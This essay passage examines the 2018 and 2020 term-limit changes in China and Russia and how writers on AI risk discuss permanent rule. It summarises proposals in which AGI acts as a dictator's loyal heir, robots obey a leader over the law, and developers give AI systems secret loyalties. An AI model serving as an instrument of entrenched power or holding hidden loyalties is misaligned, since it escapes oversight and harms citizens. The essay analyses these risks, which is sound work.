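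This method detects invented results but can't show how many votes were false. To estimate that number, Shpilkin compared turnout with the share voting yes. The stations formed two groups, one around 43 percent turnout and 65 percent yes, and another with far higher figures for both. Only the second group had the pattern of round numbers. Shpilkin treated the first group as a guide to real opinion and counted the surplus of yes votes elsewhere as suspect. The Moscow Times (2020) reported his estimate that up to 22 million votes might be fraudulent. That figure is rough, because removing 22 million ballots would still leave turnout at about 48 percent, above the 43 percent or so in the first group. Meduza's *Here's why statisticians are calling Putin's constitutional plebiscite the most fraudulent vote* (2020) notes that the two groups appeared even in Moscow, where recent results had usually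 looked fairly realistic.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the outcome a "triumphal referendum on confidence" in the president. One fair objection to the estimate of 22 million is that some regions may be more loyal, or that employers there may have brought more people to the polls. Either would raise both turnout and support without any false ballots, but neither explains why so many stations reported round numbers.

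By Shpilkin's estimate, the amendments still won about 65 percent of the genuine vote. With his turnout estimate of 43 percent, that is 28 percent of registered voters, compared with 53 percent in the official result. The fraud probably didn't decide whether the reset passed, but it allowed the government to claim the support of more than half the electorate. Shpilkin's figures also don't show how Russians would have voted if opponents had been able to campaign freely.

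### Whether Putin had already decided to stay

Putin secured the reset four years before he needed it to run again. One explanation is that he mainly wanted the option to run, whether or not he used it, so that he would not be seen as a departing leader. On this view, without that option officials would have started looking for his successor and shifting their loyalty as 2024 approached, and he would have lost authority while still in office. Putin gave this reason in a television interview shortly before the vote, saying that officials should be working instead of searching for successors.

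The text of the law fits that reading. *"Everlasting Putin" and the reform of the Russian Constitution* (2020), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, observed that the bill did not commit the Kremlin to any one plan for the succession. Putin could run again, move to the strengthened State Council, or retire with the lifelong immunity that the amendments also gave former presidents. If he had firmly decided to stay, he would have had less use for the other two options, though he might still have wanted them as insurance.

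Putin's decision to run in 2024 doesn't show what he intended in 2020. By 2024 he had invaded Ukraine, the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, and Nazarbayev's plan in Kazakhstan had failed, all of which made leaving office more dangerous. Grigoriev finds Putin's intentions less puzzling, because he regards the reset as the final step in two decades of institutional changes that increasingly served to extend Putin's personal power.

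Putin won the first of the two additional terms the reset allowed him in the election of 15–17 March 2024. Officially, he received 88.5 percent of the vote on a turnout of 77.5 percent, and the Communist runner-up received 4.4 percent. Boris Nadezhdin, who had campaigned against the war, did not get on the ballot, and the best-known opposition politicians were dead, in prison or abroad. In late 2026 Putin is 74 and in the third year of a term that runs until 2030. He can run once more without another constitutional amendment.

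### Deleting a limit and exempting a leader

China abolished its presidential term limit, so no written rule now stops Xi or any later president from staying for life. Russia kept its limit and tightened it for future presidents, but exempted Putin.

The Russian method also leaves a date in the constitution. Rivals and officials can still plan for 2036, as they once planned for 2024, whereas Chinese officials have no such date. But Russians have good reason to doubt the new date, since parliament, the regions and the Court approved moving the old one in only six days.

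## How writers on AI and permanent rule use the two cases

Writers on AI and permanent rule mostly worry about technology that would weaken the limit ageing puts on a ruler's time in power. A legislature can let a ruler stay in office longer, but he still ages, and Putin will be 83 when his last permitted term ends in 2036. Term limits play a very small part in these writers' argument, which relies on older cases, above all Stalin and Mao.

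### The succession argument

The economist Bryan Caplan made the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib before the book was published (2005), he asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If such regimes always fail quickly, they are no great danger to humanity's long-term future, but if they failed by accident, a later dictator could learn from their mistakes.

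Caplan concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. A regime could try to prevent such changes by raising its future leaders in isolation, but then it would fall behind freer countries. If it let them learn from those countries, they might lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore most feared technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries to compete with.

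Caplan's concern is whether a regime's policies last, so the finding that most autocracies survive a ruler's natural death doesn't count against him.

Stephen Clare brings AI into the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for an organisation that gives career advice. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries, millennia or indefinitely. In Clare's account, foreign enemies, internal resistance and failed successions have ended or softened every such regime so far, and advanced AI might help a dictator overcome all of these. He makes a rough estimate of the risk over about the next century by multiplying three guesses:

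| Step | Clare's guess |
|---|---|
| Technology makes permanent entrenchment possible | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to use it | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and succeed | 5% |
| All three | About 0.3%, or 1 in 330 |

The Chinese and Russian changes are mainly evidence about the second guess, because they show two powerful leaders extending their rule when they had the chance. But raising that guess from 25 to 100 percent would bring the total to only 1.25 percent. Anyone who thinks the danger is much greater has to dispute one of the other two numbers, and a term-limit repeal provides little evidence about either.

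In an estimate that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country is left. His estimate therefore depends heavily on whether rival states survive, which neither Xi nor Putin changed by staying in office. Clare also considers a lesser outcome in which a government entrenches itself permanently in one large country, perhaps with AI it bought, copied or stole. That outcome is closer to what people fear from China or Russia.

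### How AI could replace an heir

A dictator who wants his policies to outlive him has to rely on people who may change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would solve this problem. A ruler could train an AGI to understand his aims in detail, including how he would want to settle cases he had never considered. He could then give it control of the army and police, or have it supervise the machines that ran them.

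The AGI's goals would also have to stay the same. Its operators could store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data. A working AGI might still change its outlook as it learned, so the institution could restart an untouched copy for hard decisions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

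Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it, and suspect that less power might be enough. They are confident that it could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that anyone could give an AGI exactly the intended goals and rule out every source of drift. They argue that such an institution is feasible but leave open how likely it is.

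An AGI heir that shared the ruler's goals could solve the crown prince problem, because it would have no ambitions of its own and no need for a separate power base. But if the ruler was wrong about its goals, he would have given his army to a rival far more capable than any vice president. The solution therefore works only if someone first solves the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

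Life extension is the simpler route, since a ruler who doesn't age needs no heir. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung of North Korea funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people, and Nazarbayev's government in Kazakhstan funded research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

Xi and Putin have talked about living longer too. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Putin's interpreter talking about repeated organ transplants and even immortality. Xi replied that some people predicted humans might live to 150 this century. Putin would reach that age in 2102, 66 years after the amended constitution requires him to leave office. The exchange was small talk, and neither man mentioned AI. It shows that both leaders, then in their early seventies, had thought about living much longer, but not that either planned to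 rule that long.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Even an undying ruler would need soldiers, police and officials who obeyed him. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from Svolik's point that dictators depend on other people to keep power, and consider AI systems loyal to one person that could do those people's jobs. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. If developers trained the robots to obey both him and the law without specifying which took priority, the robots might help him even when his orders were illegal.

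This route addresses a greater historical danger to dictators than the other does, since regime insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. If machines did the insiders' work, a ruler could dismiss every insider, including those who had helped him take power.

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on democracies, where a leader in office might use AI for backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks on executive power. They suggest that AI could help such a leader find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, and note that an autocrat could use many of the same methods to consolidate power. Their proposed defences, such as legislative oversight and buying military AI from several suppliers, depend on institutions that can refuse a president. Russia's parliament, regional legislatures and Constitutional Court all approved the reset within a week, so such defences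 would probably do little there.

AI could make a ruler harder to overthrow even if it replaced only some of the people he relies on. A ruler with a small automated guard might survive a plot that would have succeeded against human guards, because the plotters couldn't persuade the machines to stand aside. But he would then depend on whoever built and maintained the guard. Davidson and colleagues treat this dependence as a separate danger, since developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that buyers might be unable to detect.

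### Who cites the two changes

Caplan wrote a decade before China removed its term limit, so he could not have used either case. Later works on AI and entrenched power hardly use them.

MacAskill comes closest, saying in one sentence that political leaders have recently succeeded in "entrenching and extending their power" in Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus. He doesn't mention term limits or say what the leaders did. The sentence follows a list of older purges, including the medieval crusade against the Cathars and Stalin's Great Terror. He uses it to support the claim that people in power usually try to keep it and would probably do so with AI as well.

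The six countries support that modest claim, but their political systems differ. The prime ministers of India and Hungary had no term limit to remove, and they had to keep winning national elections against real opponents. Xi has never faced such an election, and Putin faced no serious opponent in 2024. A long tenure in a system like India's or Hungary's is much weaker evidence about whether a ruler could make his position permanent.

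MacAskill also says the survival of a particular person or regime matters much less to him than the survival of values. A term-limit repeal helps one person stay in office. It would matter for the very long run only if that person used the extra time to determine what came after him.

Neither the 80,000 Hours profile nor the report by Davidson and colleagues mentions either change. The profile cites the invasion of Ukraine by Putin's Russia to show that wars of conquest still happen, and lists an article on Russian totalitarianism as further reading. Davidson and colleagues' examples of backsliding in fairly mature democracies are Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. They discuss China as a country that might one day lead in AI and as an example of growing state surveillance. They refer to presidential terms once, noting that George Washington and most of his successors chose not to seek a third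 term, to show that leaders sometimes accept limits on themselves to restrain later ones.

Online discussions more directly address whether a term limit could restrain a ruler who didn't age. In the forum post *Forever Leaders*, Howard (2024) suggested term limits as a possible answer to life extension, but thought them too fragile to be the only check. The Chinese and Russian cases are good evidence for that worry, since both limits gave way to ordinary human politics within days or weeks after the plan became public.

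### Lock-in escape velocity

The two cases fit best with what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period of power to secure a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a world government at first expect to stay in power for only 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, and then use the 20 to secure 40 more. They don't need the technology for permanent rule at the start, as long as they are still in power when it arrives. Finnveden and colleagues had described a similar process in 2023, and added that it would let a group begin before deciding exactly what it wanted to preserve.

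Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The figures below are illustrative. They assume a 10 percent risk in the first period and show the chance that a ruler or regime is still in power after a given number of periods.

| Risk of losing power in each period | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | Below 0.01% |
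| Falls slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 90% | 79% | 74% | 59% |
| Halves each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 90% | 82% | 81% | 81% |

With a constant risk, the chance of survival is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. When the risk halves each time, the later risks are too small to matter much, and survival levels off near 81 percent. In the middle row the risk also falls, but survival still approaches zero, though very slowly. Permanent rule has a lasting chance only if all the future risks add up to a finite total, as they do in the bottom row (20 percent) but not in the middle one.

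Putin's career looks a little like the first steps of MacAskill's example. His first two terms together lasted 8 years and his next two lasted 12. He used the second pair to obtain the reset, which allows him another 12. But the periods have stopped getting longer, and the last one would end when he was 83. In China, the amendment removed the legal end date, but Xi still has to renew his position every five years.

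Neither record shows whether the ruler's risk of removal is falling. A ruler who faced a 10 percent risk of removal in every five-year term would still have a 73 percent chance of surviving three terms, so Xi's long tenure would be likely even if his risk had never changed. His purges don't show whether it is falling either, because he could be eliminating the remaining threats or continually finding new ones.

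The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo. This may be because dictators have become harder to remove, but Nyrup also examines other explanations, including better medicine.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, found that a dictator's risk of losing power usually starts high, falls as he gets rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Falling risk is therefore normal for a dictator who survives his first years, and many past dictators went through such a period without coming close to permanent rule. Xi and Putin are now at ages when the yearly chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years. To reach escape velocity, their overall risk of losing power would have to keep falling while their risk of dying rose.

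### Would a ruler who didn't age last much longer?

A commenter on Howard's post replied reassuringly that immortal dictators would last only about four more years on average, because most lose power in other ways. The comment linked to an earlier discussion under another forum post, *Against immortality*. The number comes from Sandberg, who described it in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018).

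Sandberg analysed a database of political leaders with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for estimating how factors such as age change the yearly chance of an event. Authoritarian leaders had ruled for about 12 years on average, and when he removed the effect of ageing from the model, they ruled for about 4 years longer. "Relatively few dictators actually die at home in bed," he said, because the dangerous people around them bring most of them down. Caplan strongly disagreed and gave an 80 percent chance that an undying Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

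Sandberg's estimate has more evidence behind it than Caplan's guess about one man. But it describes the average dictator, and many dictators lose power within a few years, before age matters. Death is a much bigger factor for those who last. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that half of personalist leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years and were 65 or older died in office. Putin belongs to that group. If ageing accounts for about half of such a ruler's risk of losing power, eliminating it would roughly double his expected remaining time in office.

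A commenter on *Against immortality* raises a related objection: a few dictators might hold on for a very long time, and the commenter doubts that past data could reveal them. The commenter supposes that 2 percent of dictators could keep control for a thousand years if they didn't age. Those few would add about 20 years to the average for all dictators, five times Sandberg's figure. Nobody knows whether the true share is 2 percent or zero, because every dictator in the data was mortal.

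Sandberg's model also assumes that a ruler's other dangers stay the same, whereas Davidson and colleagues think AI could reduce them. If an elderly ruler has a 5 percent chance of dying and a 5 percent chance of being overthrown each year, and neither changes over time, he can expect about 10 more years in power.

- If he stops ageing and no longer risks death, he can expect about 20 years.
- If AI cuts the risk of overthrow to 0.5 percent but he still ages, he can expect about 18.
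- If both happen, he can expect about 200.

Each change alone adds less than a normal political career, so even if Sandberg is right about life extension, the combination could be dangerous. The Chinese and Russian term-limit changes did neither. Xi and Putin extended their rule through obedient legislatures and, in Russia, an obedient court, and both still depend on human soldiers and officials.
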